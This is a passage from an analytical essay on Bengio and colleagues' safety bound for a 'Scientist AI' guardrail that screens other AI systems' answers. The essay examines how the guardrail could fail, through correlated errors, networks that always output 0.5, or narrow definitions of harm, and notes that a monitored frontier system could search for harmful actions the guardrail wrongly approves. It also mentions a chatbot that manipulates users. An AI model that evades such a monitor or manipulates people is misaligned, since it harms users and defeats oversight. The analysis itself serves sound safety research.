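The formal premise requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. The first condition is easy to meet when the number of bands is finite. Let r be the smallest nonzero dangerous share in any band before training. No share can exceed 1 after training, so C_bad = 1/r always works. But R_shell is at least r, so this choice makes C_bad × R_shell at least 1, and the bound rules nothing out. The bound is reassuring only if there is evidence that C_bad is small compared with 1/R_shell.

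Narrower bands allow a smaller C_bad but can make R_shell larger. With a single band for all Predictors, R_shell is the dangerous share among random networks, which may be tiny, but C_bad must cover the whole effect of training. With narrow bands, C_bad has to cover only the differences between networks with similar losses, but R_shell becomes the maximum over more groups, so it can rise but not fall. R_shell also becomes harder to measure, because a random network almost never has as low a loss as a well-trained one. Nobody can find the dangerous share in the band of well-trained networks by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones.

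Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal about the consequences of answers (the consequence-invariance requirement). Training could then increase the share of dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something that does influence training. Suppose one Predictor in a million in some band is dangerous, but one in a thousand among those with unusually small gradients, the quantities used to adjust the network during training. Training that favoured small gradients could then multiply the dangerous share by up to 1,000. The argument removes one reason to expect a large C_bad, but it does not estimate the effect of accidental links.

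### How rare dangerous Predictors are

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that work together. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to wear each user down over a long series of replies, and the guardrail would have to approve every one. The example assumes 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

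The paper calls the 1% figure illustrative and says the theorem does not assume independence. But independence is the reason the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ share is so small. If it held, other factors would barely affect the conclusion. With a million users, there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose the 100 victims, which would raise the share only to about 10⁻¹⁹⁵⁵⁸. According to the paper's appendix, the logarithm of training's accidental boost should grow with the number of errors the harm needs. Even a boost of e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁴³⁴³, would by itself raise the share only to about 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁵⁷.

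The result changes completely if the errors have common causes.

| Independent causes behind the 10,000 errors | Share of Predictors that make all the errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 1% |

Neural networks generalise from similar examples, so an error on one conversation will often recur in others like it. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 counts only diagnosed illness as "mental-health harm", and so rates every step of a slow decline as acceptable. Then at least one in 1,000 makes all 10,000 errors, even without a hidden plan to coordinate them, because they all follow from the same definition.

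The guardrail's formula makes an even simpler failure possible. If a network ignores which answer the system releases, it will give the same estimate of harm in both cases, so the estimated rise in harm is zero and the guardrail passes every answer. The appendix suggests that starting a network with probabilities near 0.5 would make falsely low estimates of harm less common. That would help if the guardrail required a low estimate, but it requires only a small difference between two estimates, and the difference is zero for a network that always outputs 0.5.

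How dangerous such a network is depends on whose answers it screens. If it releases only its own, they will be mostly noise, which is unlikely to cause a complicated harm, but if it screens a chatbot that manipulates people, it will let the manipulation through. Barely trained networks may well fail in this way as a rule, and because R_shell uses the worst band, they could push it close to 1. The appendix also gives a version that treats each band separately and weights it by how often training is in that band, which avoids the problem once training has left the bands full of such networks.

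A low overall loss doesn't rule out the error either. The paper requires safety questions to carry some minimum weight in training. If that weight is one thousandth and the loss is the average squared error, being wrong by 0.5 on every safety question adds only 0.00025 to the Predictor's loss, which a slight improvement elsewhere could offset.

The appendix uses a geometric argument to show that dangerous Predictors are rare. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and every direction is equally likely. Those 10,000 questions then account for 1% of the total squared error on average. If they must account for at least 2% for a Predictor to be dangerous, then at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ of Predictors are dangerous, because even a doubling is extremely unlikely in so many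 dimensions.

This calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, where large errors barely change the loss. Networks with the same loss could then differ greatly on the critical questions, and a concentration of error that looked extraordinary might be typical. Safety questions given little weight in the loss would be one source of such directions.

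The researchers respond to the problem of misreading by arguing that isolated mistakes about meaning are harmless and that a systematic one would fit the data badly, as they also argue for factual statements in general. Where the meaning is uncertain, they want the Predictor to keep considering the dangerous reading and so make the guardrail more cautious. But a slightly narrow definition of harm might differ from the intended one only in cases the data never cover, and a Predictor that is confident in the wrong definition will not report any uncertainty for the guardrail to act on. The researchers describe the claim that R_shell is small as a conjecture that nobody has formally established for a specific scenario.

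### A simpler result and some tests

The paper also offers a result that doesn't depend on the claim about C_bad. Suppose the Predictor approaches the exact posterior as training continues, and the guarded system would stay within A_safe if it used that posterior. Then the deployed system's risk comes within A_safe in the limit.

This result is easier to accept because it doesn't require counting dangerous networks, but it holds only in the limit of endless training. It gives no date by which the system is safe and doesn't rule out a dangerous stage along the way. The main theorem is meant to fill that gap. The result also needs some care at the threshold, because if the true rise from an answer is exactly 0.5, the smallest error in the estimate can cause the answer to be released instead of withheld, however long training lasts.

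The researchers propose two tests that could disprove their claims. In the first, engineers would train many Predictors from different random starts, group them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training usually ends. If they found many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, R_shell could not be small. In the second, they would check whether gradients or other features that influence training help identify the dangerous Predictors among those with equal loss. If so, training may be able to concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident.

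Finding no dangerous Predictors would be much weaker evidence. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen Predictors in a band is dangerous, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the share is below one in a million, the engineers would need to test about three million and find none dangerous. A deliberate search for dangerous Predictors is more likely to find one, but it doesn't reveal how common they are. The definition of danger also refers to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for realistic questions, so the first tests would have to use small artificial worlds. The researchers accept that experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it without a supporting argument about structure.

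### Outside the bound

Even if both numbers are tiny, the theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. The counting argument applies to harms that require many errors, so it offers little protection when one wrong answer can cause the harm, such as a false assurance that a reactor is safe to restart.

The theorem also takes the designers' description of the harm H as given, so the guardrail does not cover harms that H omits. If H is the failure of one named bank, for example, an answer that ruins the bank's main lender may not count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues say that a description of harm able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think H can be imperfect here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the Predictor does not pursue it as a goal.

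Finally, the theorem covers a single Predictor, not groups of interacting Predictors or agents built on one. This limit matters because LawZero, in its announcement of the paper, recommends the Scientist AI as a guardrail that monitors frontier AI systems and blocks their harmful actions. Like the planner in the previous section, a frontier system could search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. The 2024 paper listed these loopholes among its open problems, and they remain even if training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.
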